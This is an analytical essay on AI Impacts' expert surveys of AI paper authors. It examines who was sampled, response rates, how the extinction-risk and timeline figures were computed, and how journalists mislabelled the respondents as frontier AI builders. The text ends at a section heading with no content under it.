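# Do AI Impacts' expert surveys poll the people building frontier AI?

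## The surveys and the claim made about them

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs a series of surveys called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It asks people who have published papers on artificial intelligence when machines will be able to do everything human workers do, and how likely the outcome is to be catastrophic. Journalists, campaigners and speakers often quote the results, and many present them as what the people who build AI believe about their own product.

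The best-known statement of that kind comes from *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay in the New York Times of March 24, 2023. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had taken part in a survey on AI risk the year before. They said half of them put the chance of human extinction, or of something about as bad, at 10 percent or more. Yuval Harari is a historian. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI.

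The three linked to AI Impacts' web page on its 2022 survey, which describes a slightly different group. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), invitations went to researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large annual machine learning conferences, regardless of their employer. Even if the essay's phrase is read generously, with "top academics" as one group and company researchers as another, it still associates the leading companies with a list drawn from conference proceedings.

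### The series and its terms

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, writes in the organization's *FAQ* on its methods that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey ran from June 12 to August 3 and drew 738 responses. The 2023 survey drew 2,778, and its results made headlines in early January 2024. A similar 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues is not part of the series because they reworded many of the questions.

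The forecasts concern two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines can do the same for every occupation. Respondents have placed FAOL much later than HLMI, although the two sound similar. Most headlines about catastrophe draw on a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", or "extinction or similar" for short. That wording includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. The figure journalists usually quote is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked.

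How well such answers represent people beyond the respondents depends first on the sampling frame, the list from which a survey's organizers choose whom to invite. The response rate is the share of people successfully contacted who took the survey. If those who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, the results have non-response bias, which a large number of answers does not fix. With a high response rate and a small bias, the respondents would represent the people on the list well, but it would still be a list of authors, not of employees at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

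### From paper authors to builders

Grace and her co-authors described the 2023 respondents exactly in the title of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some reporters stayed close to that description. Scientific American's critical article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, correctly described the respondents as researchers who had presented and published work at high-profile AI conferences and journals. TIME (2024) wrote of researchers with recent peer-reviewed papers "in top AI venues". These descriptions are long, and most people who repeat the figure shorten them.

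The respondents are usually called "AI researchers", including by AI Impacts. The label is mostly harmless, since people who publish at machine learning conferences do research on AI, but it becomes misleading when a speaker quotes a fraction without mentioning the survey, as in "half of AI researchers believe". Mathias Sundin, a Swedish writer, objected to this in a 2023 fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. He pointed out that the respondents were people with a paper accepted at either of two conferences in a single year, and he denied that they represent AI researchers at large. He also said the phrase "over 700 top academics" in the Times essay was wrong. His point about the wider field is fair, but authors at the main conferences are a sensible group to survey for the opinion of active researchers, and AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023.

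The word "leading" makes a bigger change. Gizmodo's 2024 article *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with "a survey of the leading AI scientists". The conferences and journals are leading ones, but Gizmodo applied the adjective to the people who published in them. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, so a doctoral student with one accepted paper could receive the same invitation as a famous professor. Further down, the article called companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "America's leading AI builders". It therefore distinguished scientists from builders, but a hurried reader sees "leading" applied to both within a page.

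Other writers applied survey results about the field to the companies. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* began with a survey of researchers and, in the same sentence, reported what "the industry as a whole" thinks. The Center for Humane Technology did something similar on the web page for its podcast *The AI Dilemma* (2023). It promised to pass on what people "inside AI labs" were telling it, and the first takeaway below that promise is the figure for half of AI researchers. The Center does not mention on the page that the insiders and the researchers are separate groups, whose views reached it by separate routes.

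Three days after the Harari essay, the same newspaper ran a column in which the claim about builders appears outright in the headline, *A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us* (Wallace-Wells, 2023). The column drew on expert surveys and on remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. AI Impacts lists it among those that cited its 2022 survey. Altman is a builder by any standard, so the headline had some support apart from the surveys.

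Writers were still making this error in January 2026, when the JLW Newsletter (2026) asked what "the people actually working on this technology" collectively believe and answered with the 2,778 respondents of 2023. An adjacent sentence correctly described them as having published at NeurIPS, ICML and other top venues. The strongest wordings are among the oldest. The Times essay appeared nine months before Gizmodo's milder "leading AI scientists". Writers seem to have made the error separately, each by choosing a livelier name for the same people.

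### The aircraft comparison

Harris and Raskin use an analogy that leads listeners almost automatically to treat the surveyed authors as the people building AI. On March 9, 2023, they gave a talk to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. The online description of the recording, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), lists the 2022 ESPAI first among its citations. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, they told the audience that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction "from our inability to control AI". In the next sentence, they compared this to boarding a plane when "50% of the engineers who make the plane" give it a 10 percent chance of going down with everyone aboard.

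Raskin used the image again in a television interview with Lester Holt of NBC. In the transcript, posted online as *Video Link*, the image again directly follows the survey figure. By March 24 it opened the Times essay, which refers to the engineers who "built" the aircraft.

The talk called the respondents "AI researchers" and compared them to engineers only in a simile. The later essay literally described them as being behind the leading companies.

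A warning from an aircraft's engineers carries weight because they have seen its drawings and test results. The ESPAI respondents are more like people who have recently published papers on aeronautics. Some work for the manufacturer, while others study wing icing at a university and have never been near the plane. If half of them thought the direction of aviation carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a passenger would have good reason to want an inquiry, and would also want to hear from the manufacturer's engineers, whom nobody had yet asked as a group.

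Sundin objected to the comparison on different grounds. He argued in 2023 that there was no airplane, or even a blueprint of one, because nobody knew how to make an AI much smarter than people. He likened asking researchers about its dangers to asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. He was right that the respondents were not inspecting a finished machine, since the survey question concerns "future AI advances" and names no system. The rest of his objection is weaker now that AI systems have become much better at working on their own and speeding up AI research. It also never offered much reassurance, because estimates of the danger made without a design are rougher and may be too low as easily as too high.

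The aircraft comparison fits better when the evidence comes from the manufacturer. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked why the world is racing toward "a technology its own builders believe could destroy us", and had readers imagine Boeing's head of safety giving a one-in-ten warning about the next generation of aircraft. The wording is nearly the same as in the 2023 headlines, but Axios did not cite the survey. It relied on named people, especially Evan Hubinger, who had just put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a role that closely matches the Boeing safety head's in the comparison.

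### What the label adds

When the makers of a product call it dangerous, listeners assume that they have inside knowledge, perhaps test results that outsiders have not seen. Listeners also hold the makers responsible, because the makers could slow down or stop. Both assumptions strengthen the argument of Harari and colleagues. Directly after the survey figure, they accuse technology companies of racing "to put all of humanity on that plane", and the reader pictures companies pressing on against the advice of their own engineers. With an accurate label, they would be accusing the companies of pressing on despite a worry common in their research field. That is still a serious charge, but it does not imply that the companies' own engineers had warned them.

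A survey of a field is good evidence of how widely a worry is shared. Grace gives this as her first reason for asking. She writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, which, if true, would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured. Thousands of answers from published researchers can show that the assumption is false much better than a handful of quotations from company staff could, since the people who speak up may be unusual.

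The accurate label also has an advantage in persuasion. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's statement for fear marketing by a company weeks away from a stock market listing. That suspicion applies much less to a university researcher who fills in a questionnaire and has no AI product to sell. Calling that researcher a company insider hides the independence that makes the answer valuable.

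### Three meanings of "people who build AI"

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "the people building frontier AI," which has three ordinary meanings. The widest covers people who publish AI research, which is the group ESPAI samples. Companies train their models with methods that first appeared in published papers, so a professor who has never worked on a commercial system has still helped build it.

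More narrowly, "the people building frontier AI" means the engineers and scientists at frontier laboratories who prepare the data, train the models and test them. Some of them may publish nothing, so a survey of authors would not reach them. Others do publish, and AI Impacts may well have written to, for example, a Google DeepMind scientist with a recent NeurIPS paper.

The phrase can also mean company leaders, such as Altman or Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They decide what their companies build and when to release it, whether or not they write code or papers. Speakers usually mean these leaders when the issue is responsibility.

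The journalist Garrison Lovely posted an excerpt from his cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. In it he wrote that "many of the people actively advancing AI capabilities" see a significant chance of apocalypse, which sounds like a claim about laboratory staff. His evidence in the next sentence is the 2022 survey, which he correctly describes as a survey of machine learning researchers. He then quotes a grim joke about the end of the world that Altman made some months before cofounding OpenAI. Lovely had also interviewed researchers at leading laboratories for the story, but he supported his claim about the people advancing AI with a survey of a different group.

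It is easy to distinguish the survey respondents from the people building frontier AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* does so on a single page of If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the building of superhuman AI stopped and have every motive to make the warning sound strong. The page first attributes the 2022 result to 738 "attendees of the academic AI conferences NeurIPS and ICML", though they were researchers who had published at the conferences and may not have attended. It then lists remarks by individual scientists and laboratory staff, each with a name, a year and a job.

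## Checking who was asked

A survey can show what the people building AI think only if its organizers invited them. AI Impacts has described how it compiled its invitation lists, so readers can trace the steps from a conference paper to a headline figure.

### From papers to answers

For the 2016 survey, which set the pattern for later waves, Grace and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. Grace and four co-authors reported in a 2018 paper that they had contacted 1,634 of these researchers and heard back from 352.

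For 2022, AI Impacts randomly divided all the authors from the same two conferences in 2021 between ESPAI and a survey run by another group. It then wrote to the roughly 4,271 people in its half whose email addresses it could find, and 738 answered at least some of the questions. Because the split was random, it made the sample smaller without biasing it.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe a much larger 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15 percent of those with working addresses and about 13 percent of the original names.

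The table also includes the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who drew on the same two conferences as the early ESPAI waves.

| Survey | List of people to invite | Contacted | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 19.8% |
| 2022 | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% |
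| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% |

The 2024 wave is missing because AI Impacts had not released its results by June 2026. AI Impacts published its FAQ on October 31, 2025, with a note that the results were "coming soon", and the note was still there the following June. In the FAQ, Grace mentions contacting tens of thousands of people in 2024 but names no venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of when AI will match people in all areas, still used the 2023 figures in April 2026. Anyone who quotes an ESPAI result is therefore probably quoting answers from October 2023 or earlier.

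Newer headlines about "AI researchers" need the same check. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the people questioned in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result reflects views inside the companies only if the organizers questioned people who work there.

### What put a name on the list

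Authorship was the only qualification, regardless of author order. Whether an author received an invitation then depended on having a working email address and, in 2022, on the random split.

AI Impacts could therefore invite laboratory researchers who had published. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which describes the training method behind the first version of ChatGPT, appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, so its authors qualified for the 2023 wave. Some laboratory researchers certainly answered. AI Impacts thanks many of the 2022 participants by name, without giving their employers, and one of them is Julian Schrittwieser, who was first author on DeepMind's paper about the game-playing program MuZero.

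The ESPAI surveys left out everyone whose work had not appeared at the chosen venues in the chosen year. OpenAI described GPT-4 in a self-published technical report in March 2023, so working on that model did not by itself put anyone on an ESPAI list. An engineer who keeps a training run going on thousands of chips cannot get on the list without a paper, and neither can a chief executive. If a laboratory publishes less, fewer of its staff appear on the list, even if the company is growing.

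Whether respondents work at a frontier laboratory matters for some of the questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked for forecasts on 39 tasks, counting a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to. An employee of such a laboratory may have seen relevant unreleased results, while a university author has to estimate from what the laboratories have made public.

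### Where the respondents worked

Grace and colleagues compare the answers of industry and academic respondents but do not report how many people were in each group. People who correct the "builders" label often call the respondents mostly academics, which may well be true but is not a published finding. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymized answers online, which are a starting point for estimating the academic share.

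The researchers measured whether people in industry were less likely to answer. They drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up public information on them, including gender, region, citations and whether they worked in industry or academia. They made their best guess when the record was unclear. People in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents.

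That figure is a ratio, not the share of respondents who worked in industry. It divides that share by the corresponding share of non-respondents, and the paper reports neither. If 30 percent of the non-respondents had worked in industry, for example, about 18 percent of the respondents would have. Given the overall response rate of 15 percent, the ratio implies that roughly one in ten of the industry authors contacted took the survey.

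Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. Their response rate was 69 percent of the average for the list, which again comes to about one in ten. Women were underrepresented to a similar degree, and people in Asia were slightly underrepresented.

These gaps would distort the headline result if the missing people held different views, but judging by those who answered, they mostly don't. AI Impacts' web page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 57.8 percent of all participants gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 59 percent of authors with more than 1,000 citations and 56.3 percent of those with more than 10,000. Industry and academic respondents also gave the same median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome.

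However, "industry" is a much wider category than "frontier laboratory" and includes chip designers, banks, carmakers and small startups. A low response from industry suggests that laboratory staff may have been underrepresented too, but Grace and colleagues did not count them separately, so the number who responded is unknown.

### Guarding against a skewed response

In 2023, 85 percent of the people contacted did not answer, and those who fear AI may have been more likely to take part. The organizers tried to minimize how much people's opinions affected whether they answered.

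The researchers kept the invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. In a pilot, they randomly picked two groups of 1,003 authors and offered $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. Payment helps because it attracts people who have no particular interest in the subject. The researchers also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Reminders seem to make a large difference. According to Grace's figures for 2022, early invitations drew a response rate of 8 to 9 percent, about half the rate reached after several reminders.

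A curious recipient could still have guessed that questions about catastrophe were coming, because the emails carried some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace tried several combinations of institutional names and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic effect on response, though she acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment.

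People could also have opened the survey, disliked its subject and left. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it and 492 of them answered nothing. Of those who began, 95 percent finished, compared with 73 percent in 2022. If questions about extinction had driven many skeptics away, more people should have dropped out partway through.

Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably overrepresented. A handful of them wrote to check that like-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of extinction or similar was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group. This is the best single piece of evidence against the suspicion that worried people produced the result, since someone who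 has barely considered a topic is unlikely to answer a survey to promote a view on it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the opposite bias as possible, with such surveys overrepresenting researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why, and only twelve used it. Two of them declined partly because they expected such research to encourage calls to slow AI progress and to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Refusals like these would tend to make the results overstate concern, but Grace doubts that they are common and expects their effect to be small.

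A response rate of 15 percent is not unusual for a survey of this size. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median of 26 percent across 199 surveys but expected about 10 percent for lists of more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers, published in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4 percent.

The 2019 survey is still a reason for some caution. Zhang and colleagues wrote to the same kind of authors and got a similar response rate, but the median probability their respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. ESPAI found 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, so a steady drift in opinion cannot explain the lower figure in 2019. More likely causes are the wording, which AI Impacts calls "similar but non-identical", and chance differences in who replied. The ESPAI figure is a fair estimate of what authors at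 these venues think, to within a few percentage points.

### What a median can hide

This careful sampling does not make the result informative about a small group within the sample. For example, suppose that 100 of the 2,704 people who answered the 2023 question about the long-run impact of HLMI worked at frontier laboratories. The figure of 100 is invented, since nobody has published the real one.

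The median of the 2,704 answers has 1,352 answers on either side. If the 100 laboratory employees had all given the lowest answers, the other 1,252 answers below the median would have come from the remaining 2,604 people. The median would then be at the 48th percentile of those people's answers. If the employees had all given the highest answers, it would be at the 52nd percentile. Any mixture of views among them would put it in between.

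About 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance. Changing 100 answers to zero, as if all the laboratory staff were convinced that AI is harmless, would lower the first share to no less than 54 percent. Changing them to 100 percent, as if the staff were all convinced that AI will kill everyone, would raise the second share to no more than 42 percent. In both cases the median would stay at 5 percent or more and below 10 percent, so a journalist would write much the same headline.

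The mean is a little more sensitive than the median. If everyone else averaged 9 percent, 100 employees certain of disaster would raise the overall mean to about 12 percent, while 100 certain of safety would lower it to just under 9. A larger group could also move the median further. With 500 laboratory employees among the respondents, it could fall anywhere between the 39th and 61st percentiles of the others' answers. But finding out what the employees think would take a separate count of their answers, because a reader cannot work it out from the combined figure alone.

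### The case for calling them builders

PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes the respondents as "the people building artificial intelligence systems". There is a reasonable case for this description, because frontier models depend on published research. A team mostly from Google first presented the transformer, the network design underlying today's chatbots, at NeurIPS in 2017, and laboratories have continued to publish at the venues whose authors AI Impacts surveys. On this view, the authors are building AI collectively, and the companies carry out the last and most expensive stage.

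The strength of the defense depends partly on how many of the papers at these six venues come from frontier laboratories, and on how many of those papers' authors replied. Grace and colleagues report neither number. If many of the papers came from these laboratories, the list would match the companies' research staff better, but it would still be a poor match for the engineers and executives who don't publish.

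The defense works for a claim about the field, such as that many of the people whose research makes advanced AI possible see a serious risk in it, but not for the claim that the companies' own staff are frightened by what they are making.

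## Checking what the figure measures

The claim in Harris and Raskin's talk and in the Times essay that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction comes from one question in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents what probability they put on "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction or similar. The question drew 162 answers with a median of 10 percent, so at least half of those 162 people gave 10 percent or more.

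A different random subset got a broader question, about "future AI advances causing" the same outcome by any route. The median of the 149 answers was 5 percent. Anyone who leaves out the words about control is describing this second question and should quote its result. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, mixed the two in an essay for TIME. As Sundin quotes him, he wrote that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, which describes the broader question but gives the result of the narrower one.

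The two results look inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was due to either chance, since different people answered each question, or the representativeness heuristic. This is the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than a general statement because it better fits what people imagine. Sundin complained that campaigners had picked the question whose answer put the risk twice as high.

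### The results from 2023

AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2023, added a version limited to the next 100 years, and gave each respondent one of the three at random. Nearly everyone also answered a separate question in which they assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What respondents gave a probability for, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
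|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The question about control again had the higher median, but the last column shows that a small difference in answers was enough to double it. People mostly answered in round numbers, and hardly anyone chose a figure between 5 and 10 percent. The median was therefore 5 percent in the group where 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 10 percent in the group where 51 percent did. That gap of four percentage points could have arisen by chance. Sundin was right that campaigners quoted the higher of the two medians, but the two groups' opinions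 differed much less than the medians suggest.

The choice between median and mean matters more. For the broadest extinction question, the median of the 1,321 answers is 5 percent and the mean is 16 percent, because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A writer could accurately report either figure. The mean for extremely bad outcomes is lower, probably in part because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five options. It had also fallen from 14 percent in 2022. That year, 48 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, and a quarter gave them no chance.

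Even a correct median is easy to misread. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5 percent does not mean that about 5 percent of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* made a different mistake, reporting that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. That majority had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and about two thirds of them had given at least 10 percent.

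"Wipe out humanity" is also narrower than anything AI Impacts asked about. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that she cannot tell how much of respondents' probability was for literal extinction rather than humanity permanently losing power or some other disaster. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents described catastrophes in their comments that people would survive.

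A writer can report the result properly in little space. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, gives the full wording of the broadest question, the median, the mean and the number of answers (1,321) in one sentence. It then compares the result with the audience's median before the event, which fell in the 40 to 60 percent band. It cautions against reading too much into the gap because the audience had chosen to attend, the organizers had added a condition to the question, and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

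### Did only 4 percent answer?

The best-known rebuttal of the "half of AI researchers" claim, by Sundin, is that too few people answered. AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people and 162 answered the question about control, so Sundin put the response rate at 4 percent and called any far-reaching conclusion unreasonable. He also cited a 2023 fact-check of the same claim by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was not convinced by the survey either.

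Sundin's division is correct, but the result is not a response rate, because most of the people he counted as failing to answer the question never saw it. Grace explains in the FAQ that AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents so that a short questionnaire can cover many topics. In 2023, on average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90 percent answered even the most-skipped question. Sundin's method would give a pollster who split a questionnaire into ten random versions a response rate of at most 10 percent, even if everyone invited answered every question they saw.

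Random assignment does make a result less precise. With 162 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at the usual 95 percent level, so the true share among people willing to take the survey could be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent. That is precise enough for a rough statement like "half", and the 2023 result of 51 percent, with a margin of about 4 points, supports it.

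The rebuttal is stronger where people actually declined or dropped out. Grace calculates that even if the 5 percent who left the 2023 survey early had been the least worried, and the least worried 5 percent of the remainder had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5 percent. The same worst case would matter much more for 2022, when 27 percent left early, putting the true median at about the 32nd percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. But that case would require everyone who left to be less worried than everyone who stayed, which is unlikely because the 2023 survey got similar results with far fewer people leaving.

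In the discussion under Grace's 2024 post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated how much the people who never started the survey could skew its results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones, a reported 40 percent giving at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would really be about 20 percent. He found a factor of three implausible, because the largest differences between demographic groups were around 1.5, and thought the true share might be 30 or 50 percent. Another commenter, lilly, was more critical and pointed out that leading medical journals expect response rates above 60 percent. Christiano's range seems a sensible allowance for nonresponse in the 2023 figures. It is wider than the sampling error, and even at its low end a large minority of researchers are worried.

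### What the questions leave open

Scientific American reported in January 2024 that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

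His objection applies to the question about long-run outcomes, which assumes that HLMI will arrive at some point. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that, and who answers 10 percent, is giving only a 5 percent chance that HLMI arrives and turns out extremely badly. But the three extinction questions do not contain that assumption, and people who answered them gave slightly higher probabilities.

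Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction and left unclear what the AI could do or when. One respondent who answers 5 percent may be thinking of an engineered virus, while another may be thinking of governments slowly handing their decisions to machines. The median combines their answers without showing whether they have the same scenario in mind.

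Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. She adds in the FAQ that half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up.

Respondents may also find small probabilities hard to express. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others on members of the public. People who first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave probabilities of extinction from AI almost a million times lower than people asked in the ordinary way. Grace doubts that this explains the ESPAI results, since a person who means one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Her argument is persuasive about rounding, but she and her colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply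 to their respondents, even if quantitative training offers some protection.

The answers about catastrophe also come from a mostly hopeful group. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though 48 percent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Fifty-five percent said people's concerns about future AI risks stem largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower one and 38 percent a faster one. Campaigners who cite the extinction figure to support a pause are drawing a conclusion that most of these respondents did not.

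### The forecasts of when

The survey's forecast dates need the same care because there are two sets. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) and another group when machines would be able to do every occupation (FAOL).

| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
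| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive close together, but the 2023 forecasts are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. One possibility is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Another is that the FAOL group first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them how much those jobs involve.

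The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability, and half gave the probability of HLMI within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. The first group gave a median of 20 years for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. The second group put the chance within 20 years at 30 percent, and did not reach 50 percent until asked about 40 years.

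The "2047" in the table is calculated from the responses, and no respondent needs to have written it. Each person gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50 percent. They had good reason not to average the years directly, because some respondents answered "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years. Those entries greatly inflate the mean. For the FAOL answers, Adamczewski reports a mean time to an even chance of about 784,000 years and a median of 70.

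Adamczewski recommends combining the answers on tasks and occupations, which gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The exact years depend on his own choices, and he has very little confidence that his use of the median improves on the averaging in the original paper. His more useful finding is that the HLMI forecast has received far more coverage than the FAOL forecast, so readers have mostly seen the earlier date without being told there is a later one.

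### Forecasts from October 2023

The 2023 dates come from answers given in October of that year. In the roughly 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the FAOL date 48 years closer. Opinions that can shift so far so quickly may well have shifted again by the end of 2026, so a writer should not present the 2023 dates as what researchers think now.

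Any comparison with later events has to use the survey's exact conditions. For example, the combined forecast gave AI at least an even chance of matching, within ten years, the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students. Grace and colleagues note that in July 2024, nine months after the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was fast progress, but it did not meet the survey's condition, because the contest was different and a silver medal is not the top result.

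Another task was to solve a famous, long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". In the combined forecast, the date by which this had a 50% chance of happening was later than the date for HLMI, although HLMI covers every task, including those of mathematicians.

The forecasts are also hard to check because they concern what the best-resourced laboratories could do, not what they have done. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, noted that a forecast can be shown to be too late but not too early, because even if AI has not yet done a task, a laboratory might have been able to achieve it had it tried.

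### Two sentences rewritten

A careful writer can repair the usual claims by naming the respondents, the date, the question and the statistic. Take "Half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction." An accurate version, using the newer and larger sample, would be:

In October 2023, 661 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Of these, 51 percent put it at 10 percent or higher.

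The usual claim about timelines is "The people building AI expect it to reach human level by 2047." It should read:

In October 2023, 1,714 people who had published papers at six leading AI venues forecast when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another 774 people who had published at these venues, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a combined forecast of 2116.

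## Checking what laboratory staff have said themselves

The closest ESPAI comes to a result for laboratory staff is its 2023 comparison of industry and academia, where both groups gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or a similar outcome. If working for a company made researchers much calmer about AI or much more afraid of it, the industry median should have differed from the academic one.

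The match helps the case for calling the respondents builders in the loose sense. The industry answers count against the objection that the headline figure comes from academics with no experience of commercial systems. The survey can also detect differences between groups, since in 2016, 2022 and 2023 Grace and colleagues found that respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

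Groups with the same median can hold quite different opinions. For example, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome could be 5 percent in two groups, even if 30 percent of one group and 49 percent of the other put the chance at 10 percent or more. "Industry" also covers far more than frontier laboratories, so claims about the laboratories need evidence directly from their staff.

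### Interviews in laboratories and universities

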